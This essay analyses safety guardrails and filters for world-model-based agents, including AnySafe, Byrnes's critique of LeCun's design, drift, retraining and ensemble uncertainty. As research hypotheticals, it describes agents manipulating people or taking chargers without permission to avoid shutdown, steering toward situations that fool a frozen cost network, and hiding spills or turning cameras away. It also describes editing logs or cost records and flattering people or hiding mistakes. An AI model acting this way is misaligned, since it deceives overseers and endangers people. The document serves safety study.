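A filter with a frozen classifier also has only one definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change that definition while the robot is running. In the paper, a robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, and the user defines failure with an image of chocolates lying where they must not go.

The system encodes this image as a latent state $z_c$ and compares it with the robot's current latent state $z$. First, a small network called a projector converts both into vectors, $\tilde z_c$ and $\tilde z$, that are meant to keep only the features relevant to the failure. The safety margin is the negative of their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

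$$\tilde\ell(z;z_c)=-\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z,\tilde z_c)$$

A state is in the failure set if its margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$. With a threshold of −0.8, a scene with a similarity of 0.9 to the user's image counts as a failure, and a scene with a similarity of 0.3 does not.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold $\delta$ using pairs of images that people have labelled as showing the same failure. With 99 pairs and an accepted miss rate of 10 per cent, $\delta$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 margins. The similarity measure should then recognise at least 90 per cent of new pairs of the same kind. This guarantee covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the safety value $V$ and assume errors in $V$ are small. To train $V$, they treat randomly chosen images from the world model's recordings as constraints, so that the filter learns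 to avoid whichever constraint image a user supplies later.

The flexibility caused little loss of performance in their tests. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, AnySafe's backup policy kept a toy car safe 92 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a filter trained on a single fixed region. Calibration also worked roughly as intended. When the labels treated positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other as the same failure, the car's closest approach to the forbidden point averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. On the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three ordinary filters, each trained for a different part of the table. When the user's image showed a region between two of these parts, only AnySafe detected the danger.

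All this depends on what the system treats as similar. The projector learned similarity from the car's true positions in pairs of images for the toy car, and from the pixel coordinates of the objects on the table for the arm. A user can therefore move the forbidden region but can't introduce a different kind of failure. Someone who supplies a picture of chocolates beside a laptop might mean that nothing sticky should touch the laptop, but the filter will only keep objects away from that spot. The designers made position the relevant feature through their choice of labels. When the filter measured similarity using the world model's own latent states instead of the projector, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.76.

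AnySafe also needs dense labels to train its similarity measure, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's image resembles images in the world model's training data. A hospital could give a general agent a letter that should never have been sent, as an example of what to avoid. The training of the similarity measure would determine whether the agent then avoided letters with similar wording, letters about the same patient, or letters that breach confidentiality.

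This flexibility also conflicts with LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable, even to changes from outside. Anyone who can give AnySafe a new image can replace a strict constraint with a lax one. A general agent will surely need some constraints that users can set, such as which files are confidential this week. Its designers would have to separate these from the permanent ones and control who can change them.

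### LeCun's case for simple rules

LeCun addresses the problem of definition by using many guardrails, most of them simple. In August 2025 he responded to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, to give AI systems something like a parent's instinct to protect a child. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own approach. He named two broad guardrails, subservience to humans and empathy, and many low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these to the instincts that evolution has hardwired into animals, including the drive to care for their young.

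Instincts show that a drive can be partly innate and still guide behaviour in situations that didn't exist when it evolved. For example, people who grew up with smartphones still look after their babies. But an engineer can't learn from this comparison how to write a guardrail, because nobody has a formula for the parental instinct either.

In the July 2025 session that Digital Watch transcribed, LeCun said that his architecture would be safe by construction, but that how to "design or train those objectives and those guardrails" remained open. He called this "not a solved problem" but not an infeasible one. The word "train" allows for guardrails learned from data, like the robots' classifiers.

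As with aircraft, LeCun expects engineers to work out the details by trial and correction. They would start with systems about as capable as a rat or a cat, which would leave time to make them safe before anyone builds a human-level system. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is heavily regulated and AI is not. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already has to pass careful testing and get official approval.

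This plan is convincing for the low-level rules. An arm that swings too close to someone will do so in a laboratory, where engineers can see it and adjust the rule. Subservience and empathy are much harder to correct this way, because an agent's designers may not notice that it has learned the wrong version of empathy until it has options it never had during testing.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed criticism of the guardrail terms in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to a controllable and kind agent, but argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to achieve this, and that LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on the subject.

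Byrnes first argues that some of the suggested terms make an agent harder to control. LeCun's list includes equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. If an agent has a cost for low battery charge and predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them or by finding a charger it can use without permission. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Byrnes writes that removing the three terms would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because ordinary tasks, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives.

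This argument is stronger the further ahead an agent plans. A robot that looks two seconds ahead gains nothing by securing next month's electricity, but an agent that plans for months could gain a lot, and LeCun wants agents that plan over long periods. He can reply that guardrails exist to rule out such plans, so the outcome depends on whether the guardrails against manipulation and power-seeking work.

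Byrnes therefore tries to construct the social terms. He imagines paying workers to rate a robot's video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, train a neural network to predict it, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. He then describes people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, deliriously thanking the machine that keeps the drip running. The network would probably give this scene an excellent score because humans are present, they appear joyful and full of praise, and nobody is in pain.

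A designer could add a rule against restraining or drugging people, but Byrnes argues more generally that the frozen network has to judge situations far outside its training data, and that the agent's search will steer toward the situations the network misjudges. An agent that can edit films might discover that certain textures make the network give absurdly high scores, and then make such films for itself. The critic has the same weakness, because it must estimate costs for plans unlike anything in the agent's past, and an agent capable of inventing new technology would compare many such plans. This is the planner's selection effect again, but the error is now in the cost rather than the prediction, so it would persist even with a perfect world model.

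Byrnes admits that he had to guess how LeCun would implement the social terms. In LeCun's design, for instance, the cost receives an estimated state of the world rather than raw video. That changes the example, but the argument still holds because a network that scores latent states also has to generalise. Byrnes also says it doesn't follow directly that the agent would want the heroin scenario, but he considers something like it likely. His evidence is that neural networks are known to do badly on inputs chosen to fool them. No experiment has tested an agent of this kind with a social cost.

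Byrnes and LeCun disagree largely about what should come first. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species and thinks people should stop the rest of the work until they know how to make it care about humans. LeCun thinks people will learn this as they build weaker systems. His approach requires mistakes to show up early, while they are easy to correct. A mistake in the arm-swinging rule probably would, but the mistake in the film-editing agent would stay hidden until the agent could edit films.

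### Answers to the objection

The forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* complains that LeCun has not responded to any of this criticism. LeCun admits that guardrail design is unsolved, which is close to Byrnes's main claim, but he draws a much more optimistic conclusion.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes repairing the design by adding an "Altruism Controller", a module that would record how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms, such as people's happiness, and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. Saving energy and gaining information may reasonably dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, but the happiness of the people around it should count for more when it plans a whole day. If instrumental terms account for an unusually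 large share of the day plan's appeal, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure itself.

This is a sensible warning system because it needs no list of forbidden plans. It would probably detect an agent that began hoarding resources at people's expense. However, it relies on the same social score that Byrnes expects the agent to inflate. Suppose that social terms usually supply 70 per cent of a day plan's appeal. A plan to hoard batteries might lower that share to 10 per cent and set off the alarm. The heroin plan might raise it to 95 per cent, so the controller would rate the plan as highly altruistic and raise no alarm.

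The essay also suggests filling the critic with components trained to judge whether plans show good reasoning in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. It concedes that people disagree about these disciplines. A reader replied that it would be unclear what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Byrnes's question therefore remains unanswered.

A better argument for the architecture is that people could inspect its motives more easily than a large language model's. The agent writes out a plan, predicts its consequences and gives each cost term a value. An engineer could see that the agent chose a plan because of the battery term, or a separate program could search the predicted states for something catastrophic before the agent acts. This is a substantial advantage, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right cost in advance. A person who saw the predicted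 outcome of the heroin plan would recognize the problem, whatever score the frozen network gave it.

But someone has to translate latent states into terms that people understand, and the translation can only show what the latent states contain. Inspection also takes time that a robot replanning ten times a second doesn't have, so it is better suited to slow, high-level decisions, such as a treatment plan or a large purchase. When the agent acts in the fast, reactive Mode-1, there is no plan to inspect.

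### Where learning returns

Even if designers freeze a guardrail formula they trust, other parts of the agent still learn, and three of them affect what the formula can do.

The critic can outweigh a guardrail without changing it, because LeCun adds the critic's estimate of all costs beyond the horizon to the intrinsic cost. Suppose carrying the mug quickly has a guardrail cost of 4 because of a likely scald, and carrying it slowly has a guardrail cost of 0. If the critic correctly estimates later costs of 3 for the quick plan and 5 for the slow one, the totals are 7 and 5, so the planner chooses the slow plan. If it wrongly estimates 9 for the slow plan, the totals are 7 and 9, and the planner chooses the quick one. Making the guardrail a hard constraint would prevent this, but only for harms that occur within the horizon.

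The planner relies on the critic alone to account for later harms. According to LeCun, the critic can be trained on states the agent perceived or states its world model predicted, so it can pick up the world model's mistakes. In the simplest version of training, the critic learns to estimate the average future cost, so a planner designed for the worst case can't distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent small cost. LeCun mentions that the critic could instead predict a distribution of future costs, which would preserve the difference. But no training method can teach the critic about a slow disaster that has never appeared in the agent's memory or its world model's predictions.

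Another is the configurator, which adjusts the encoder and the world model for each task even if designers stop it from changing the guardrail weights. LeCun wants it to prime perception to extract the information relevant to the current task. If the kitchen robot's task is to find a spoon in a drawer, the configurator might tune its perception to cutlery, and the latent state could omit a child's fingers on the edge of the drawer. The guardrail would then fail to respond to the fingers, even at its full weight.

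AnySafe offers some evidence that a narrowly chosen representation is dangerous. Agrawal and colleagues tried running the toy car's filter entirely on the projector's output, which kept only the information needed to measure similarity, mainly the car's position. The backup policy then kept the car safe only 50 per cent of the time, down from 92, because the projector had discarded the car's heading, which the policy needed to avoid failures even though it wasn't needed to define them.

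A separate safety encoder with its own predictor would help here too, provided the configurator can't adjust either. The agent would be somewhat less efficient, since LeCun wants it to share one configurable world model across tasks to save hardware and reuse knowledge.

Even then, the guardrail needs a learned readout for quantities such as the distance to the nearest person. LeCun's rule about swinging an arm shows why. A designer might write it as

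$$G=v^2\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{d_0}\right)$$

where $v$ is the speed of the robot's hand in metres per second, $d$ is the distance to the nearest person and $d_0$ is a safe distance, say 1 metre. At 2 metres per second and half a metre from a child, the cost is $4\times0.5=2$. Now suppose the child is under a blanket, and the readout doesn't recognise a person there. The nearest person it does recognise is 3 metres away, so the cost is 0. The formula is immutable and correct, but the word "person" in it refers to whatever the readout has learned to detect.

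Simple rules can still be useful. Recognising people is a well-defined task with plentiful data, and engineers can test a person detector on millions of images, including some of blankets. A readout for "obeying humans" would have to determine who has authority, what they meant and whether they would still want it if they knew the consequences. Guardrails therefore range from almost entirely formula, such as a limit on motor force, to almost entirely readout, such as empathy. Hardwiring protects the first kind well but does very little to protect the second. Even a good readout may lose accuracy if the encoder keeps learning after designers freeze the readout.

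### Lowering the cost without reducing the harm

A guardrail cost responds to the agent's estimate of the world. Let $w$ be the real situation, $c$ the condition of the sensors and $o(w,c)$ the resulting observation. The measured cost is then

$$G_{\text{measured}}=G\big(E(o(w,c))\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder. The designers want the agent to lower this number by improving $w$. It can also do so by changing $c$, or by changing some feature of $w$ that the sensors depend on.

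Suppose the kitchen robot has spilled hot coffee beside the guest. Each step with visible coffee outside the mug costs 1, and the horizon is 20 steps. Leaving the spill costs 20, wiping it up takes 12 steps and costs 12, and dropping a napkin over it takes 3 steps and costs 3. The planner therefore chooses the napkin, and the coffee keeps running towards the guest's lap. Unlike model exploitation, which depends on wrong predictions, this kind of tampering works best when the world model predicts correctly, as it does here in predicting that the camera will show a clean napkin.

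Defenders of the proposal can reply that the cost should apply to the state of the world rather than to the latest camera image. LeCun's agent has a memory, and he wants world models to learn that objects continue to exist when hidden. If the latent state still represents the coffee under the napkin, covering it does not lower the cost. This is a good defence against crude tricks, and extra sensors would strengthen it. It fails when the agent can affect the evidence before the coffee enters its memory, for example by turning the camera away before a risky movement.

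The robot experiments provide almost no evidence about whether an agent would interfere with its own observations. In the AnySafe tests, the camera stood apart from the arm and the robot could only move and turn its brush, which gave it little opportunity to interfere. An agent with access to computers could edit logs, change settings or choose which reports to open. These robots have not shown such a failure, so the risk is inferred from the structure of the cost.

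LeCun's design has some built-in protection against edits to the guardrail itself. The planner scores every predicted state with its current cost module. If it considers deleting the spill term, it still assigns the full cost to spills predicted after the deletion, so deletion alone makes no plan look better. The critic weakens this protection because it learns from recorded costs. If a bug or an edit ever caused the agent to record zeros, the critic would learn that the states leading to those zeros are low-cost, and the planner would begin to favour them. Designers would have to protect the record of past costs as carefully as the formula. The essay that proposed the Altruism Controller concedes that if a robot can tamper with itself, "all bets are off", including for the intrinsic cost.

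Training could have a similar effect without any action by the agent. LeCun notes that the gradient of the cost can flow back to train the perception module. An encoder trained on that gradient could lower the cost by representing a table with a spill as clean. Designers can prevent this by blocking the gradient before it reaches the encoder and training the encoder on prediction alone.

Engineers can fix a camera to the ceiling and keep the guardrail's code in read-only memory, but some of LeCun's suggested drives take their input from people. One drive on his 2022 list makes human praise rewarding, and an agent could get praise by doing good work, flattering people or hiding its mistakes. A hospital agent penalized for complaints could make the complaint form hard to find. Designers can't prevent the agent from influencing these people, because its job is to deal with them.

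## What happens when the world or the model changes?

A guardrail that works when an agent is deployed can fail later, even if nobody changes its formula. The physical world may drift away from the one the model learned. People may change their behaviour in response to the agent. Engineers may also retrain the world model without updating the guardrail cost, so that the same latent values represent a different situation. Roboticists have measured physical drift many times, often on real machines. The argument about people comes from economics, and the argument about retraining rests on theory and a small experiment in which the component left unchanged was not a guardrail.

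### Wind, ice and ageing parts

Small flying robots are convenient for studying drift because a fan or a hanging weight can make their models wrong. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) flew a palm-sized quadrotor past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. The robot crossed the safety limit in six of eight flights when the filter's model assumed still air, but never when the model adapted to the wind. They also simulated a harder course with an unknown payload and a wind that kept reversing.

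In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that takes the tyres' grip on the road as an input, then gave it the wrong grip value in simulation.

Batteries and rotors change too. According to *L1Quad* (2023), the cells of a typical drone battery fall from 4.2 to 3.2 volts in use, and thrust falls with the square of the voltage if the motor command stays the same. That voltage drop reduces thrust by about 42 per cent. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, measured the remaining effect on a real quadrotor whose electronics already compensate for voltage. They compared two flight policies, only one of which received the voltage as an input. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026) simulated damaged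 rotors.

| Change | Size | Robot | Effect if the controller doesn't allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload and wind | 30% more mass, 0.07 newtons of reversing wind | Simulated quadrotor with filter | Collision in 14 of 26 runs |
| Road friction | Grip of 0.72 where the filter assumes 0.92 | Simulated car with filter | Car leaves the track in 73% of trials |
| Battery | Normal discharge | Real quadrotor, no filter | Tracking error of 8.5 cm instead of 7.2 cm |
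| Rotor damage | 80% loss of effectiveness | Simulated quadrotor, no filter | Loss of control in every figure-eight flight |

In the simulated friction tests, the true grip was 0.92, and an error of 0.10 in either direction caused no failures. An error of 0.20 caused failures in about 40 per cent of trials, and an error of 0.30 in about 90 per cent. A record without failures would therefore not show how close the filter was to its limit. Sahin and colleagues also tested a full-size car, which stayed on the track throughout, but their largest error there was 0.12, close to the 0.10 that caused no failures in simulation.

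Assuming too little grip was also dangerous, because the filter then made corrections that didn't suit the real tyres. So designers can't always make a guardrail robust to drift by making it pessimistic.

Drift can also stay hidden during normal operation. The simulated quadrotor with the damaged rotor hovered stably at every level of damage and lost control only in demanding manoeuvres. *Indicators of resilience* proposes detecting such damage during gentle flight by measuring how slowly the robot settles after small disturbances. This approach is attractive for other systems, but it requires a known normal behaviour for the system to return to.

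The same drift affects longer plans more. As the world drifts from the model, the model's error grows and the safe horizon from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shrinks.

### Adapting on the move

Robots deal with drift by correcting their models as they go, which engineers call online adaptation. AL-Sunni and colleagues' system compares 250,000 candidate models, each with a different sideways force. At every step $k$, each candidate $j$ predicts the movement that has just taken place, and the system adds up its errors over the last $W$ steps:

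$$\mathcal E^{\,j}=\sum_{i=k-W+1}^{k}\big\|x_i-\hat x_i^{\,j}\big\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the measured state and $\hat x_i^{\,j}$ is the candidate's prediction of it. The filter then uses the candidate with the smallest total. A more cautious version accepts an action only if it is safe under every candidate whose total is within some tolerance of the smallest. On the real quadrotor, $W$ was 3 and the filter ran 50 times a second, so observations of the old wind dropped out of the sum after 0.06 seconds.

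AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the filter is safe under several conditions. The bank must contain a model that is at least as pessimistic about the safety margin as reality, the tolerance must be wide enough to retain that model, and a safe action must exist. The controller cannot calculate the tolerance in flight, so the researchers chose it by experiment. Preparing for every possible wind at once is a poor substitute. In their simulation, a filter that did this avoided all the obstacles by climbing out of the arena within 0.35 seconds, and never reached the goal.

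A bank can cover the possible sideways forces because two numbers describe each one, but no one could write such a bank for the ways a market or a hospital might change. A general agent would need a method that learns the change without a list of possibilities. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a 38-gram quadrotor in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network learned the effect of the wind during the flight. The controller ran 100 times a second but received a new network only twice a second, and the predictions came close to the measured disturbance only after 35 seconds. Until then, a wide safety margin based on recent errors compensated for the network's errors.

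Two older adaptive filters let the quadrotor come too close to the obstacles 53 per cent of the time. The new filter did so 0.4 per cent of the time when the first network started after 20 seconds of data, and 1.4 per cent when it started after about 4 seconds. A filter designed for the worst case reduced this to 0.06 per cent, but stayed about 70 per cent farther away from the obstacles.

Adaptation can prevent an accident only if

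$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{update}}+T_{\text{recover}}<T_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the change, correct the model and get back to safety, and $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm occurs. In one of AL-Sunni and colleagues' tests, the quadrotor with the fixed model hovered beside an obstacle for about 8 seconds before it crashed. A window of 0.06 seconds leaves plenty of time. A network that needs 35 seconds would come too late without its margin, although the winds in the two studies differed, so this comparison is rough.

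Sometimes a filter can't update its model soon enough to prevent a crash. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a car approaching a patch of black ice, where the friction coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.25 and the filter's estimate changes only once the car is on the ice. At 20 metres per second, the ideal stopping distance is about 20 metres on the dry road and 82 metres on the ice. A filter that relies on the dry estimate may not brake until the obstacle is 20 metres away. If the ice begins there, the car can't stop in time even if the estimate is corrected instantly.

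The car has to slow down before it can detect the ice from its own prediction errors. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge the driving conditions in advance. On snow, controllers that didn't adapt slid out of their lane in bends at 50 kilometres an hour and above, while the one with advance warning slowed to an average of 44 and completed all 18 runs. This favours LeCun's side of the argument, because a general agent's broader knowledge could help it recognise many kinds of ice.

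Very fast adaptation has its own drawback, because a brief disturbance and a lasting change can look the same after a single step. The model should ignore a bump to the kitchen robot's arm, but if someone fills the mug, it should keep accounting for the extra weight. In *ε-WM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use two corrections, a fast one that loses half its strength in about three steps and a slow one that builds up in response to lasting errors. In simulation, this reduced prediction error by 16 to 34 per cent compared with the best rival method. They measured only predictions, so the effect on safety is still unknown.

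A general agent's errors may take much longer to detect. If a hospital agent makes 200 decisions a day and complaints take 90 days to arrive, it will make 18,000 decisions before the first complaint can be used to correct its model. Faster signals, such as daily test results, would reveal some harms sooner, but a misunderstood letter may produce no signal before the complaint.

### Why a working filter starves its successor of data

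Wind affects every moment of a flight, so a quadrotor can learn about it without crashing. Learning where failure begins is harder, because a working safety filter prevents most of the failures the quadrotor could learn from.

Suppose a robot would spill sweets in one lift out of 100, and its filter prevents 95 per cent of those spills. Nakamura and colleagues used 150 recordings with spills to train their world model. Collecting that many would take the robot about 15,000 lifts without the filter and 300,000 with it. When the filter stops a lift, nobody learns whether the sweets would have spilled, so there is also little evidence of when the filter is too cautious.

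The spills that get through are valuable because they show what the filter misses. But they are few, and if engineers retrain the model only on recent recordings, the training data will contain almost no failures. Seo and colleagues' plain filter did no better than guessing when it was trained only on safe expert drives. A successful filter could therefore lead to a worse one at the next update, and the problem would last until failures became common enough to learn from again.

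Engineers should keep the old failures in the training set, but those were recorded before the change, and a spill with last year's bag may be a poor guide to how this year's bag spills. Roboticists can also switch off the filter in a laboratory and spill sweets on purpose to collect new failures. A hospital can't run such tests on patients, though it could run some of them in simulation.

### When people respond to the guardrail

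People, unlike the wind, can change their behaviour in response to the filter. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship fitted to past data may break down once a government bases its policy on it, because people revise their expectations when policy changes.

Suppose unemployment in per cent is

$$U=5-0.5\,(I-I^e)$$

where $I$ is inflation and $I^e$ is the inflation that people expect. In all the years for which there are data, people expected 2 per cent. A model fitted to those years shows that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The central bank therefore aims for 6 per cent inflation, and the model predicts 3 per cent unemployment. In the first year the prediction is right. Then people come to expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5, and the country is left with the higher inflation.

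A world model can make the same error. It may have correctly learned how people respond to each action, but only for people who were used to a different policy.

A self-driving car's model might learn from ordinary traffic, in which other drivers cut into a gap of a certain size 5 per cent of the time. The car's filter brakes hard whenever someone cuts in. After some months, drivers might recognise the car, know that it always gives way, and cut in 30 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 such gaps, hard stops would rise from 50 to 300. If one hard stop in 200 ends in a rear-end collision, expected collisions would rise from 0.25 to 1.5, even though the filter still brakes as its designers intended.

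A trial with a few cars would probably miss this, because few drivers would meet one often enough to learn how it behaves. Retraining on the new traffic would correct the 5 per cent figure. But if the new filter leaves larger gaps, drivers may cut in even more, and the model will be out of date again. The process might settle after a few rounds, and some changes in people's behaviour would improve safety, for instance if cyclists learned they could rely on the car to stop.

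These numbers are invented, and applying the critique to guardrails is an inference. In the closest case from the drift experiments, Sahin and colleagues told a professional driver to force their full-size car off the track. The filter altered the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time and kept the car on the track in every session. This is impressive, but all the driver's commands had to pass through the filter, and the actions of other road users would not.

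A general agent would deal with many people who could gain from its guardrails. If a hospital's purchasing agent will pay any price once the stock of a drug falls below five days' supply, suppliers have a reason to deliver late. Lucas's answer to this problem was to model people's aims and how they form expectations. A world model trained on data from many different policies might learn some of this, but the data can't include responses to a guardrail that nobody has used yet.

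### A fixed cost over a retrained model

When AL-Sunni and colleagues' quadrotor adapted to the wind, only its prediction of the next position changed. Its safety rule kept the same meaning because it was defined by a distance between measured positions. A guardrail computed from latent states can change meaning when the model changes, because retraining the encoder can alter what the coordinates represent.

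Suppose the kitchen robot's latent state has two coordinates, where $z_1$ is the tilt of the mug and $z_2$ the speed of the arm. The guardrail adds a cost when the first coordinate exceeds 0.8. Engineers then retrain the world model, and the axes rotate:

$$z_1'=0.6\,z_1+0.8\,z_2,\qquad z_2'=-0.8\,z_1+0.6\,z_2$$

The coordinates of a badly tilted mug on a motionless arm change from $(1,\,0)$, which violated the limit, to $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, which has zero guardrail cost. The coordinates of an upright mug on a fast arm change from $(0,\,1.1)$ to $(0.88,\,0.66)$, so it now counts as unsafe. The threshold is still 0.8, but it now applies to a mixture of tilt and speed.

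The training objective doesn't prevent this. If the predictor rotates along with the encoder, neither term of LeWorldModel's loss changes, because a rotation preserves distances and a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. The model's predictions about the mug stay the same too.

A pure rotation is easy to repair. In this example, $0.6\,z_1'-0.8\,z_2'$ recovers the tilt, and two stored scenes with known tilts would be enough to find that combination. But someone has to change a guardrail that was supposed to be immutable. Real retraining can also merge, split or discard the things a model represents.

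De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this harder case. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal refers to the movement of atoms and whose new model, based on quantum physics, may contain no atoms. If $U$ gives a value to each state of the old ontology, the agent needs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and can then use

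$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=U(\phi(s))$$

De Blanc chooses the map that makes the two models agree as closely as possible on the effects of actions and on what the agent will observe. In the worked example, an agent assumes a corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The map matches the left and right ends with the old left and right ends, the second new position with the second old one, and the fourth new position with the third old one. The new middle position has no clear counterpart, so the map assigns it to the second old position with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496.

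De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end. The translation preserves that goal, but it may not preserve a guardrail. Suppose the second old position is forbidden, with a cost of 1, and the agent must avoid any expected cost above 0.5. The middle position then has an expected cost of 0.503 and is forbidden. If the third old position is forbidden instead, the middle position has an expected cost of 0.496 and is allowed. The corridor is symmetrical, so this difference comes only from small numerical errors in the search for the map. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies.

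*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a frozen guardrail. Nijjer trained agents on a sequence of small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. After the first puzzle, Nijjer froze the network that chooses actions while the world model continued to train on the second. In three runs, the frozen network then scored 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 on the first puzzle. Agents whose action network kept learning fell from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12, so freezing gave no protection. The world model no longer trained on the first puzzle, so it had probably lost information about that puzzle as well as changing its coordinates.

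The results were much better when the world model kept training on old experience alongside the new. The reward predictor, which also kept training, distinguished successes from other moments about as well as before. It is more like a guardrail cost than the action network is, because it also turns a latent state into a score. Nijjer still found that the latent space had shifted, and concluded that components trained along with the model adapt to the shift while frozen ones get worse. While the encoder is changing, designers can keep either the guardrail's parameters or its meaning constant, but generally not both.

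Training the cost together with the model has its own risks. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), letting the reward and value terms shape the encoder made the latent state collapse in four of five runs, and the robot's successes fell by more than half. Designers could refit the cost after each update without letting it influence the encoder, but they would then have to check that nobody had weakened the cost. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists drifting representations among the field's open problems.

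Designers could also freeze the whole world model. Nijjer tried this in a single run, which ended early, and the agent failed to learn the new puzzle because it practised only inside a model of the old one. A better compromise may be a separate safety encoder with its own predictor, like the encoder that Mootz and colleagues trained. Retraining the planner's model would change neither, so the guardrail's inputs would keep their meaning. But the guardrail would become less accurate as the world changed, and it couldn't represent hazards that only the newer model had learned about. Guardrails that read a sensor directly, such as a limit on motor force, are unaffected when a model's internal coordinates change.

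Engineers can test an update before they release it, whichever design they choose. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether the old and new models disagree on any decision that matters for safety, such as whether a plan is acceptable. For a guardrail, engineers would run thousands of stored plans through both models and examine each one whose verdict changes. The tilted mug case would be among them. The test can't cover plans that nobody stored. A changed verdict may also be a correction rather than a fault, so someone has to know which verdict is right.

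## Does the agent know when its predictions are wrong?

Several remedies described so far need an estimate of where the world model is wrong. UNISafe refuses unfamiliar predictions, and a penalty on uncertain plans blocks too many safe ones unless the uncertainty is high where the errors are. Engineers can't measure the error while the agent is planning, because the outcome hasn't happened yet, so they use a substitute, most often ensemble disagreement.

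An ensemble is a set of predictors trained for the same job, each from different random starting values and often on a different sample of the recordings. The predictors give nearly the same answer where recordings are plentiful, because they all fit those recordings, but their answers spread apart where recordings are scarce. Engineers use the size of the spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

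Suppose the kitchen robot is about to slide a mug along the counter, and $K$ predictors estimate how far it will go. Let $f_k$ be the estimate of predictor $k$, $\bar f$ the average estimate and $y$ the true distance. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2$$

The left side is the predictors' average squared error. The first term on the right is their disagreement, and the second is the error they share. The robot can calculate only the disagreement in advance. If three predictors estimate that the mug will slide 29, 30 and 31 centimetres, their disagreement is 0.67. If the mug slides 30 centimetres, that is the whole error. If the counter is wet and the mug slides 45 centimetres, the shared error is 225 and the disagreement is still 0.67. A large disagreement therefore proves that some predictors are wrong, but all of them can be wrong even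 when the disagreement is small.

The predictors in a world model can easily share an error because they usually learn from the same recordings and receive their latent states from the same encoder. If the encoder produces the same latent state with and without a child's hand on the table, every predictor receives the same input in both cases, so their disagreement is also the same. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that UNISafe's ensemble may not accurately reflect the world model's uncertainty, because the ensemble is separate from the model that makes the predictions.

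### A slippery floor and a new lamp

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested disagreement between predictors on a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on top of one frozen image encoder and changed the simulated world partway through each run. The table compares one-step predictions after the change with predictions from the same run without the change.

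| Change | Error in the block's position | Error in the latent state | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse while the predictors agreed more closely. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of these runs, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had changed. Disagreement rose most, by 13 per cent, when the lighting changed, although this had no effect on how the block moved. A robot that relied on this signal would therefore be more cautious after a lighting change than on a slippery floor.

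Unlike the lighting change, which altered the predictors' inputs, the slippery floor altered what happened next given the same inputs. All the training recordings came from one kind of floor, on which the block moved only while the disc was pushing it. The current picture and the action were almost enough to predict the next picture, so training gave the predictors little incentive to use the block's earlier motion. To check this, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier pictures with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. Even on the slippery floor, the prediction error changed by less than 3 per cent. A separate classifier could partly distinguish the two floors from the same latent states, so the encoder had kept some information about the floor.

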